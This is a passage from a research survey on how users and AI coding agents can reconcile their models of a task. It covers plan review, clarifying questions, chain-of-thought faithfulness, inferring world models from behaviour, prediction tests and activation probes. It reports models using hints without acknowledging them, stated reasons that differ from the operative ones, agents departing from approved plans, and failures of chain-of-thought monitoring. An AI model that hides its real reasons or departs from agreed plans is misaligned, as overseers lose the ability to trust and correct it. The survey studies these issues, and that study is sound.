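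A supporter of this view can also set aside the question of what goes on inside the agent. If a contractor tells a homeowner "I'm assuming this wall carries no load," the statement is useful whatever the contractor was thinking, because the homeowner can check the wall, object, or hold the contractor to it later. We often treat what people tell us as commitments, and we could do the same with agents.

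*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for when an agent may act, and the agent's statements are one way to satisfy it. An action usually presupposes certain claims. For example, cancelling a customer's reservation presupposes that only one reservation fits the name. The agent may act only if, for each such claim, it has seen that the claim holds, the user has answered a question about it, or the agent has disclosed it while the action can still be undone. The coding agent could log in to the server and check, ask the developer, or write "I'm assuming 3.9" in a draft that nobody has deployed yet.

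Disclosure only works if something prompts the agent to disclose. If a search returns the same result whether one reservation matches or two, the agent has the same context in both cases and will go ahead without asking equally often. Zhao and colleagues derive this as a bound on any agent, and they also tested 36 earlier agents with tools that revealed more or less about a second match. Most of these agents acted on the record they could see when the tool only gave a count that included the second one, but most stopped when the tool listed both. The newest Claude and GPT models always opened the second record and then never went ahead with the action. Better agents can therefore follow up a clue, but they still need one. If the repository's only clue is an old configuration file that names Python 3.9, the agent has no more reason to question its assumption after someone upgrades the server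 than it had before.

### How current agents bring up their assumptions

Coding agents mostly do model reconciliation through plans. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes the plan modes of Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, in which the agent reads the relevant files, runs commands to trace how data moves through the program, and drafts a plan of its changes. The developer can ask for revisions before the agent edits any code. Kiro and GitHub's Spec Kit split the plan into a specification, a technical plan and a list of tasks, and the developer reviews each document before the agent writes the next. Agents can also ask clarifying questions, although language models ask fewer of them than people do.

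A plan shows the developer what the agent intends to do, but usually not which steps rest on guesses. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners, one of whom described a plan that couldn't be carried out because of a network restriction that another team had documented deep in its wiki. Another said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". An agent would list such constraints among its assumptions only if it had some reason to suspect them.

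Six of the ten developers skimmed the plans, limited the time they spent on them or accepted them without reading them closely. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or meant to inspect the code afterwards. One spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the resulting code line by line. Spending little time on plans may be sensible, but it can leave a wrong assumption unnoticed until the agent has built something on it.

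Two research prototypes are designed to make assumptions harder to miss. Felder and colleagues' system, Waypoint, replaces the long chat message with a structured plan in which the developer can challenge individual assumptions and add conditions that the finished software must meet. Aporia, which Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) present in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, asks the programmer yes-or-no questions about the design, such as whether a conference website should hide reviewers' names from authors. With each question, it provides arguments for both answers and links to the relevant code. It stores the programmer's answers in an editable list and writes tests for each one.

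### Whether users catch wrong assumptions

Listing assumptions seems to help less than one would hope. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft Research, each with twelve participants and an agent that operates a web browser. In one task, participants asked how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. The agent also assumed that the user didn't live in Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed. The system had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

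For the last study, the researchers built an interface that listed each task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Each participant judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, four with the new interface and four with an ordinary record of the agent's steps. Accuracy was 72.9% (35 of 48 judgements) with the ordinary record and 77.1% (37 of 48) with the new interface. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. They took about 230 seconds to catch an error with the new interface, compared with 271 with the ordinary record. When they missed an error, they were more confident in their judgement with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

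Twelve people are too few for precise estimates, and the interface changed several things at once. The researchers also wrote the lists by hand from the agent's records, and an agent's own list might well leave out more. One participant accepted a result because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense. A reader can judge from the list alone whether an assumption is plausible, but usually has to look elsewhere to find out whether it is true.

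Reviewing a plan in advance carries a similar risk. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), users of an everyday assistant could add, edit and split the steps of its plan before it acted. Felder and colleagues cite the study as evidence that a plausible plan can increase misplaced trust. In their own experiment, 16 developers reviewed plans both in Waypoint and in the built-in plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. With Waypoint, more of the developers' interventions concerned what the software should do and how to verify it, and fewer concerned how the plan was presented. They also spent longer on the review, felt more in control and were more willing to accept the work. The last result is hard to interpret, because participants in the Microsoft study also became more confident when they were wrong.

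The results for questions are more encouraging. Fourteen programmers added features to a conference website, once with Aporia and once with Claude Code, both running the same language model. Afterwards they described from memory how their software treated different users. Kasibatla and colleagues compared these descriptions with the code and found that 4.7% of the rules described with Aporia were wrong, against 12.1% with Claude Code. Participants also made about three times as many design decisions with Aporia. The lower error rate is a direct measure of successful reconciliation, because the users' picture of the program came closer to the program itself.

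The experiment can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the stored answers and the tests. Its questions also concerned choices that were the programmer's to make, such as whether reviewers stay anonymous. A programmer can't be mistaken about such a choice in the way that someone can be mistaken about a server. A developer who wrongly believes production runs 3.12 would answer a question about it without hesitation, and the agent would then share the error.

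### When the stated reason is not the operative one

The main objection to relying on an agent's statements is that it can give a reason that had little to do with what it did. The Microsoft studies contain a small example. The agent consistently treated the user as a non-resident on the aquarium's website, where visitors have to tick a box to claim the resident price, and as a resident on the Seattle Children's Museum's website, which shows all its prices on one page. "I assumed you live outside Washington" would accurately describe the aquarium result, but the tick box seems to be why the agent treated the user differently on the two sites.

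Researchers test for such gaps by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that an expert favours option A. They collect the cases in which the model switches to the suggested answer, then check whether the reasoning it writes before its final answer mentions that the hint played a part. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the method to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who found that models often followed such hints without mentioning them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

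Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions, six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency, at 35.5%. The exact figures depend on the classification method, since three methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. But the differences between models are much larger, so a developer can't assume that findings about one agent's reasoning apply to another's.

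In a keyword count from the same study, models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but in only about 28.6% of final answers. Users mostly read final answers, plans and summaries, and the leading companies don't show them the raw reasoning. The text that is easiest to use as the agent's model therefore seems to leave out more than the reasoning does.

Subbarao Kambhampati, who helped to develop model reconciliation, argues that even the raw reasoning should not count as a record of thought. In *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) call this text "intermediate tokens", to avoid suggesting that it must mean what it appears to mean. They first point out that developers typically reward a reasoning model for a correct final answer and ignore the text before it, so training does not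 directly make that text a true account of how the model reached the answer.

Experiments with maze-solving models show that reasoning text can help even when it makes no sense. Researchers trained models to imitate the step-by-step records of a standard search algorithm, so that they could check every step. Valid steps were only loosely correlated with correct solutions. They then trained models on records that paired each maze with the steps for another one. These models did as well as those trained on the right records, and sometimes better. Accuracy fell only when the training data mixed the two kinds, which suggests that a consistent pattern mattered more than its meaning. In a separate study, showing participants the reasoning text or a summary of it made them more likely to trust an answer, whether it was right or wrong.

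This is good evidence that reasoning text can be useful without being meaningful. It is weaker evidence about a coding agent that writes "the deployment file says 3.9" in plain English, because a small model trained on swapped maze records could not learn what the records are about. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that intermediate tokens can sometimes be interpretable, but argue that users can't rely on this and that trust should come from checking the solution. That would be enough for many purposes, but a developer who asks for an explanation may already know that the code works and still want to know why it was written that way.

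### Text that the model needs

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint tests confuse an incomplete account with a false one. A language model does many things in parallel, so any account of that in a few sentences will be incomplete. They sampled several reasoning texts for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 texts mentioned it was close to 90% for one small model, Gemma 3 4B, but below 50% for two Llama models. Extra samples made almost no difference for hints hidden in formatting or metadata. Text that never mentioned a hint could still pass on part of the hint's influence to the model's answer.

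Some omission is acceptable in model reconciliation, since a minimally complete explanation also leaves out most of the model. But the planner leaves out facts that the user doesn't need. A language model's omissions don't follow this rule, so it may leave out the very fact that the user has wrong. Another sample might have included that fact, but this is little help to a user who didn't see it.

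A stronger reply applies to text that the model needs in order to reach its answer. A model that can answer a question immediately may write reasoning that only justifies an answer it has already reached, but if it needs to write out intermediate steps, those steps have to carry information. To test this idea, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave three models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, together with clues to the answers (*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, 2025). Some clues took work to decode, such as an arithmetic expression inside a software change log. In 21,272 runs where the model could not use the clue without writing out its reasoning, METR found only three in which the text plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue.

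Under this relaxed standard, a text passed if it contained the steps, even if it gave a false source for them, such as a dream. That is enough for detecting that a model used a clue, which another language model could do in 99.3% of cases after seeing the problem, the reasoning and the output but not the clue. It isn't always enough for correcting an agent, because a developer who reads a sound argument from "3.9" to "no match statements" may still need to know whether the number came from the server or from an old note.

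Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found a more serious gap. They asked small and medium-sized models to diagnose patients from lists of attributes, and removed one attribute at a time. Let p₁ be the chance of a correct diagnosis when the attribute is in the prompt and p₀ the chance when it is not. The attribute must then have influenced at least this share of the correct answers:

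(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If the model is right 50% of the time with the attribute and 40% without it, for example, the attribute influenced at least a fifth of its correct answers. On a thyroid task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of an 8-billion-parameter model's correct answers, and a note about the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The reasoning text almost never cited either as a factor. The model needed that text in all these cases, since its chance of answering correctly without it was below 1%.

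A model can need to write out its reasoning to reach an answer without having to mention every factor that affects the answer. In METR's experiment, the model had to work through the clue, but a patient's sex can slightly influence many steps of the reasoning without being a step itself. Bürger and colleagues expect text to become informative about a factor when the model has to devote a long enough stretch of its computation to it, though they haven't tested this.

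The Python example is a hard case by this standard. A capable model can presumably get from "production runs 3.9" to "don't use a match statement" without writing anything, so the reason could easily be missing from the text. The developer should learn more from the text if the agent had to work out the version from several deployment files, because the agent would then have to keep track of what it had found.

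### Holding the agent to what it said

Commitments avoid much of this difficulty. If the developer agrees to a sentence in the agent's plan, such as "the code will run on Python 3.9", and an automatic test enforces it, that sentence can become a requirement, just like a version named in the project's settings. It then helps explain the finished code whether or not it describes anything inside the model.

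An approved plan is not a commitment in this sense without a test, because agents often depart from plans. Felder and colleagues cite a study of 16,991 runs by programming agents, which found that the agents frequently deviated from the plans they were given. Aporia attaches tests to each of the programmer's decisions and runs them while the agent writes the code. But tests enforce only what they cover. One participant in the Aporia study wrote that unrelated users could see nothing of a paper, when the code let them open the PDF.

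Kambhampati and colleagues similarly exclude tool calls from their criticism of intermediate tokens. They treat these calls as commitments to the outside world, because the tool must be able to interpret the call and the effects may be irreversible. A log showing that the coding agent opened a file naming 3.9, or ran its tests under 3.9, is better evidence than a remark in its reasoning, but it doesn't show that the version was the reason for the chain of tests.

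Enforcement can make code follow a choice, but it can't make a factual claim true. A test of the code can ensure that it runs on Python 3.9, but not that production uses that version. The agent's sentence therefore needs to be split into a requirement that software can enforce, "The code will run on 3.9," and a claim about the server, "Production runs 3.9," which someone has to check by looking at the server or asking whoever maintains it.

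If the claim appears in the plan, the developer can correct it before the agent writes any code. If the developer asks only after seeing the code, the answer "3.9" still gives them something to check, but it may not be the reason for the chain of tests. The developer can set a requirement for the next version without knowing whether it was. Allowing 3.12 does not ensure a match statement, so a developer who wants one has to ask for it, and can then have an automatic check look for it.

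## The view that the agent's behaviour shows its model

A developer who doubts the agent's answer can watch what the agent does instead. Suppose that over several weeks the coding agent never writes a match statement, turns down a library that needs Python 3.10, and always runs its tests under 3.9. This pattern could be evidence of an assumption hidden somewhere inside the agent. A bolder view is that assuming production runs Python 3.9 simply consists of acting as though it does in enough different situations. On this view, an observer could work out the agent's model from its behaviour, without building one or relying on the agent's account of itself.

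### Beliefs as patterns of behaviour

The idea comes from the philosophy of mind. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes the intentional strategy, a way of predicting what a system will do. The observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predicts that it will pursue those desires given those beliefs. People predict one another this way all the time, and they can also use it to predict that a chess computer won't take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" by this strategy really does have beliefs. Whether it has them is an objective matter, but an observer can confirm it only by checking how well the strategy predicts its behaviour.

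Under this strategy, Dennett's rule is to credit a system with every relevant truth that its experience has made available to it, and to treat a false belief as an exception whose origin needs explaining. The explanation usually consists mostly of true beliefs. If the coding agent wrongly assumes 3.9, it may have correctly read a deployment file that named 3.9 before someone upgraded the server. With that explanation, the developer knows which file to fix.

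Dennett also doubts that beliefs are much like sentences stored in the head. Language often forces people to be more exact than they were before they spoke, as when a diner orders baked beans and the waiter asks how many. Similarly, an agent asked "Which Python version does production run?" may have to name a version, though its behaviour may have reflected only a tendency to avoid recent features.

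Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, gives each belief a stereotype, meaning a cluster of dispositions that people associate with it. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge is disposed to say so, to look there when they want a beer, to offer one to a thirsty guest, and to feel surprised if the beer is gone. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. The better a person fits the stereotype, the more accurate it is to say that they have the belief. (Some of these dispositions, such as feeling surprise, involve conscious experience, and it is a separate question whether a language model has any.)

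The stereotype for believing that production runs Python 3.9 might include avoiding match statements, answering "3.9" when asked for the version, and pointing out the discrepancy if 3.12 appears in a log. Some departures from the stereotype are excusable. A stingy person can believe there is beer in the fridge and still not offer any, and an agent that assumes production runs 3.9 can use a match statement in a script meant only for the developer's laptop.

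An agent that replies "understood, 3.12" and then writes another long chain of tests is harder to excuse. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) discusses a similar case, a person who sincerely says that all races are intellectually equal but often acts otherwise, and concludes that the person is somewhere between believing it and not believing it. That may also be true of the agent, but the developer can't enter an in-between belief in a model, because the search for an explanation needs statements that are either in the agent's model or not.

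Many philosophers hold instead that a belief is a representation inside the believer that plays a certain causal role. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel objects that this view assumes too much about how minds are built. Someone who studies only behaviour can leave that question open, but still needs a way to turn behaviour into a model that a program can compare with the user's model.

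### Working out a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of tasks must have learned how its environment works, and that an observer can recover this knowledge from the agent's choices alone. Their method infers a model from the agent's goals and actions, whereas a planner uses a model and a goal to choose actions.

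In their setting, the environment has a finite number of states. When the agent takes an action in one state, the environment moves to another state with some probability P. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities. Two numbers describe how capable the agent is:

- The goal depth, n, is the largest number of sub-goals in the goals that the agent can handle. "Go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher" has a depth of two.
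- The failure rate, δ, measures how far the agent falls short of an ideal one. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The agent can have any design and any training, and it doesn't have to satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice.

The observer learns the probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose that restarting a certain service works 70% of the time and that the agent will restart it ten times. It can aim for at most r successful restarts or for more than r, and its first action commits it to one of the two. The odds are as follows:

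| r | Chance of at most r successes | Chance of more than r successes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most 8 |

A good agent switches from "more than" to "at most" when r reaches 7, the median number of successes. An observer who sees this switch can conclude that the agent is acting on a success rate of roughly 65% to 74%, even if it has never stated one. A larger number of restarts would narrow the range. For an estimate P̂ obtained in this way, Richens and colleagues prove that

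|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and the goal depth is 101, the error is at most about 0.07 for a perfect agent (δ = 0) and at most 0.1 for an agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate (δ = 0.5). An agent's behaviour can therefore reveal a good deal about its model even if it fails often, as long as it can pursue long goals.

An agent that aims only at the immediate result of its next action needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. It would choose a restart over a full reinstallation whether their chances of success were 90% and 80% or 10% and 5%. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can narrow down the probabilities from the choices of such an agent, even an optimal one.

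They also tried a simplified procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The average error still shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals, which suggests that the method tolerates some incompetence.

This setting is very different from a coding agent's. The theorem assumes that the rules of the environment never change, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it always makes the same choice given the same history and goal. In practice, someone may upgrade the server, a deleted database may be unrecoverable, and a language model samples its outputs at random. The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the whole state of the environment. Such an agent would already know which version of Python the server runs, so the developer's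 puzzle would not arise.

### Certifying one transition at a time

The theorem requires an agent to be competent at every goal up to a given depth, though the proof uses only a small subset of these goals, all of which the agent must be good at. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that real agents are specialists. They prove that if an agent is less than optimal and chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone, then for any failure rate below 1, it fails more often than that on some long goal. One weak spot can therefore remove the guarantee even for parts of the environment that the agent knows well. Conversely, agents often succeed with a badly wrong model of the parts their task doesn't depend on, much as a language model trained on Manhattan taxi rides can give good directions from an incoherent street map.

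Lu and colleagues therefore certify single transitions, where a transition is one combination of a state, an action and the state that follows. Their test asks the agent to choose between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1 successes in n attempts. By the binomial formula, r + 1 successes are more likely than r when

P > (r + 1) / (n + 1)

The point at which a perfect agent switches therefore places P between two neighbouring multiples of 1/(n + 1). With ten restarts and a 70% success rate, the agent would prefer seven successes to either six or eight, which places the rate between 7/11 and 8/11, or 64% and 73%. For a certified transition and a failure rate below 0.5, the error is at most

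1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

When P is 0.5 and n is 101, a perfect agent's choices determine P to within 0.005 under the new bound, compared with 0.07 under the earlier one. At a failure rate of 0.1, the new bound is 0.04 and the earlier one is still 0.07. At 0.2, the new bound is slightly worse, at 0.09 compared with 0.08. The method therefore suits agents that are very good at a few things.

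In a simulated maze, Lu and colleagues put a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent found a nearly optimal route to the key and then the door. When sent to the pen and paper, it often got stuck in loops. Knowing which transitions are certified is useful for deciding where to trust an agent, especially in tasks that depend on one critical step, such as logging in to a website.

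To certify a transition, someone must already know its true probability or have a good estimate from a simulator or logged data. The procedure works out the range of probabilities that the agent's choices imply and certifies the transition only if the true value lies within that range.

### Where the agent is wrong

Both theorems derive the model from the agent's competence, and a competent agent's model is close to the truth, which limits the theorems' use for explanation. If the agent is right about the server, the developer can learn the same thing by looking at the server, and if the agent is wrong, the guarantee weakens or disappears. Richens and colleagues instead have in mind environments that agents understand better than people do, where people could learn things from a recovered model that they couldn't easily find out for themselves.

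The restart example shows how the guarantee fails. Suppose the agent believes that restarts work 90% of the time, but the true rate is 70%. It keeps choosing "more than r" until r reaches 9. When r is 8, it chooses an outcome with a 15% chance over one with an 85% chance. Its success rate is then less than a fifth of the best possible, so δ is above 0.8 and the bound is too loose to be much use.

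The Python example is starker. One can fit it into the theorem by treating the crash as a transition. Deploying a match statement either always crashes the server or never does, so P is 1 or 0 and the bound is zero. The recovered estimate is then exactly right for any agent that meets the competence requirement. But an agent that wrongly expects a crash doesn't meet the requirement, because it would bet on crashes that never happen. So the theorem, though at its most precise here, doesn't help with the agent that puzzled the developer.

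Richens and colleagues point out that an observer could recover the agent's own model, true or false, by assuming that the agent does nearly as well as possible by that model's standards, rather than in the real environment. An agent that believes in the 90% rate would switch at r = 9, and the observer would correctly infer a belief of about 90%, which is what reconciliation needs. But this method assumes from the start that the agent has a model and acts on it consistently. Someone who wonders whether the coding agent assumed anything about the Python version can't settle the question with a method that presupposes it did. Okcu and colleagues' finding that agents' actions can depart from their measured beliefs also gives reason to doubt that agents act consistently on their beliefs.

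Lu and colleagues also prove that if an agent performs poorly at a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour counts as good. They treat this as a warning because they want to recover the true model. A developer might welcome the false model as an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but one can construct such a model even if the agent knew the facts and planned badly. For this reason, Lu and colleagues make no claims about uncertified transitions. Likewise, the long chain of tests makes sense if production runs 3.9, but that alone is weak evidence that the agent thought so.

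### Asking only for prediction

A more modest proposal is that the user only needs to be able to predict the agent, not recover its model. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* already includes this requirement in its framework for the dinner-party robot. Part of its test for success is that the person can predict the robot's policy, the rule that maps a situation and a goal to the next action. This requirement doesn't refer to the robot's PDDL file, so it would make just as much sense for a coding agent without one.

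This view would hold the agent's model to a standard that researchers have always had to accept for the user's model. Nobody can read the user's model, so researchers have had to ask people questions to find out whether an explanation worked. The dinner-party proposal has the person restate each update and fill in a questionnaire about the facts after each task. Restating an update shows that the person heard it, and the questionnaire shows whether they remember it. Neither shows that they can use it, but correctly predicting the robot's next action would.

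In 2019, planning researchers came close to this approach from the other side. Sreedharan, Olmo Hernandez and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, did without a model of the user but kept the robot's. In their example, a warehouse robot carries boxes to a chute and occasionally makes a detour to a docking station, which puzzles a new employee. The robot recharges its battery there, but it also has to take fragile boxes there for inspection. It has a list of messages it could give the employee, each stating a fact from its own model. Since it has no file of the employee's beliefs to search, it learns a labelling function from people's reactions:

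L(step, messages) = 1 if a person who has received the messages finds the step understandable, and 0 otherwise

The robot then chooses the messages that minimize

cost of the messages + α × number of steps labelled 0

where α sets how much a puzzling step matters compared with a longer explanation.

To see whether people's reactions were regular enough to learn from, Sreedharan and colleagues recruited 45 people online. Each watched eight runs of the robot and labelled its steps, receiving a message before every run except the first. The researchers excluded the seven people who found nothing puzzling in the first run and trained a decision tree, a simple classifier, on the other 38 people's labels. Its average score in cross-validation was 0.935. This is less impressive than it sounds, because only about 7% of the labels in a held-out sample marked a step as puzzling, so a program that called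 every step understandable would have been right about 93% of the time.

A better sign is that the tree produced a short, sensible explanation. It predicted that people would accept the detour once they were told that fragile boxes need inspection at the station, even if they weren't told that this box was fragile. They could infer that from the detour. The formal definition of a complete explanation requires both facts because it doesn't account for what people can infer.

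The labelling function doesn't require the messages to be true, as Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge. A coding agent that learned from developers' reactions in the same way, but had no model to take its messages from, would favour whatever message stopped the questions. Accurate prediction is a better target than acceptance, because testing developers' predictions can expose an explanation that leads them to expect the wrong behaviour.

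### Do explanations help people predict language models?

Researchers have begun to run such tests on language models. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" when asked whether dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A user would expect it to give the same answer about starfish. If it answers "no", the explanation has failed, even though the answer about dolphins was correct. In open-ended tasks, an explanation can rarely pick out a single output, but it can still narrow the possibilities, for example to summaries that mention a certain event.

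Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran the largest of these tests. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Other language models then predicted the answer in a similar case, such as a patient who differed in one or two respects, both with and without the explanation. The score is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes:

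(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An improvement from 70% to 80%, for example, removes a third of the errors. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors, depending on the model that gave them.

Between about 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it steered the car into the men.

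Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The Claude 4.5 models' own explanations removed 30.2% of the errors, and the replacements removed 28.0%. In the other families, the model's own explanations also did better, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. This is evidence that models know something about themselves that an outsider doesn't. But the gaps are small, which means that most of the benefit came from a reasonable account of the task, which another model could have written without knowing how the first one reached its answer.

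People seem to benefit much less from explanations than language models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first after seeing its answer to a related question and then after also seeing its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Two language models given the same kind of task gained far more accuracy, about 15 percentage points for the stronger one and 30 for the weaker. On the questions that people also answered, one language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, when coin flips would match 50%. Results from simulated users may therefore be weak evidence about real ones.

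The volunteers' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion the volunteers could apply to the new question. One explanation mentioned that eligible students in the United States get free or cheaper school lunches, and a volunteer correctly inferred how GPT-4 would answer when asked whether students are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant to the new question. After reading one that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, a volunteer abandoned a correct prediction about police officers.

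These questions and patient records are fairly ordinary cases. Explanations have so far helped less when an agent does something odd, which is when a developer is more likely to want one. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. The explanations that two Qwen models gave without special training didn't help any of five simulated users predict the models' behaviour. After the models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations helped the weaker simulated users but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would change the model's behaviour, and these were often wrong.

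### Right predictions for the wrong reasons

A user can also predict an agent correctly without understanding it. The simplest way is to work out the right answer and assume that the agent will too. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found signs of this in simulated users that had to predict how a text classifier would label short texts. The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier mislabelled half of them, so a user who always gave the correct label would score 50%. With no examples or explanations, the simulated users still scored above 70% on several datasets, probably because they made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Explanations made little difference to the scores. On one set of biographies, a method that explained the label "dentist" with terms such as "dentistry" and "teeth" scored exactly the same as one that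 listed academic words counting against the label.

The developer can similarly predict the agent's behaviour by asking what a good programmer would write. The more capable the agent becomes, the more often this prediction will be right and the less it will reveal about whether the developer understands the agent. The same difficulty limited the theorems, since a competent agent's behaviour follows the facts, which makes its particular assumptions hard to see. Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases in which the system makes mistakes. For a coding agent, the useful cases are those in which it does something the developer would not have done.

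An agent can also become easier to predict without its explanations getting any better. In *Self-CTRL* (2026), researchers trained a model to act in line with the rules it stated. Other models' accuracy at predicting its behaviour rose from 73.0% to 78.5% even when they couldn't see the rules, apparently because the training had made the behaviour more conventional. A user may be glad of such an agent, but this is closer to explicable planning, where the agent does what the user already expects, than to explanation. A prediction test has to compare users who saw the explanation with users who didn't, to separate the explanation's effect from improvements with other causes.

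Even a user who relies on the explanation may have the wrong reason in mind. Any of the three possible sources of the coding agent's chain of tests (the version number, the surrounding files or an old habit) would lead it to leave match statements out of the next handler in the same file, so a correct prediction there doesn't distinguish between them. Other tasks do:

| New task | If it assumes 3.9 | If it copies nearby files | If it has an old habit |
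|---|---|---|---|
| Another handler in the same file | No match statement | No match statement | No match statement |
| The first file of a new project for the same server | No match statement | Match statement possible | No match statement |
| The same handler, after the agent sees that the server runs 3.12 | Match statement possible | No match statement | No match statement |

A developer who has kept an agent's context can come close to putting it back in an earlier situation with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a human colleague. Because the agent's outputs vary, the developer should run it several times with each version of the context. The agent may have more than one reason for its behaviour, in which case the results will be less tidy than those in the table.

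Dennett could reply that "the wrong reason" means only a reason that would lead to a wrong prediction somewhere. If two accounts of an agent predicted the same behaviour in every possible situation, including its responses to new information, there would be no further difference between them. This reply seems fair, and it turns the objection into a demand for better tests. But no finite set of tests covers every situation, and a developer will run only a few.

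The most useful tests are those in which the developer corrects the agent, because misunderstanding the agent's reasons does the most damage there. Suppose production runs Python 3.9 and the agent avoids match statements for that reason. A developer who attributes the agent's if/elif chain to old habits will predict its code correctly for months. Then they tell it to modernize the file, it complies, and the service fails the next time it starts.

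## The view that the model lies in the agent's internal activations

A developer may not be able to tell from the code whether the agent avoids match statements because of the Python version or out of habit, but could look inside the language model while it writes. A language model turns each token of its context into a long list of numbers and revises that list in a series of steps called layers. These lists are its activations. On this view, if the agent is assuming that production runs Python 3.9, that assumption is somewhere in the activations, and the right tool could find it.

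### How a probe works

The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a chosen variable from a model's internal activations. To build one for the Python version, a researcher would do the following:

1. Choose the variable, which here is whether production runs Python 3.9 or 3.12.
2. Collect labelled examples, such as 2,000 coding tasks from projects whose files make the version clear, half with each version.
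3. Run the language model on each task and save its activation h from one layer, at the token where it is about to start writing code.
4. Using most of the projects, find weights w and a constant b that make the probability below high for 3.9 projects and low for 3.12 projects.
5. Test the result on the remaining projects.

P(3.9) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The term w·h multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds up the results. The probe receives only the activation, not the text. If it does much better than chance on the held-out projects, the activations contain information about the version. The developer can then apply the probe to the puzzling run, even if the version doesn't appear in any of that run's files.

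*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) describes how researchers have used probes to recover grammatical structure, factual knowledge and sentiment. Researchers have also used probes to recover the state of the board in a game.

### Why look inside

The developer wants to know what the agent relied on when it wrote the code. The agent writes a plan before the code and answers questions after it, but its activations exist while it is choosing each token. Anything that affects the choice, whether from the context or from training, has to act through them. If the version number shaped the chain of tests, it must have left a trace in the activations.

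Activations also don't depend on what the agent chooses to report. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) imagine a language model that interviews job candidates and justifies its recommendations. The model might rely on a candidate's race while citing other reasons, and only examining its internal activations could show whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

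Researchers can also change one list of numbers in the activations, leave the rest unchanged, and run the model again from the same point. This gives activations an advantage over a transcript, which shows only what the agent wrote and did.

### When a reading counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein set out four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like. Each is a matter of degree.

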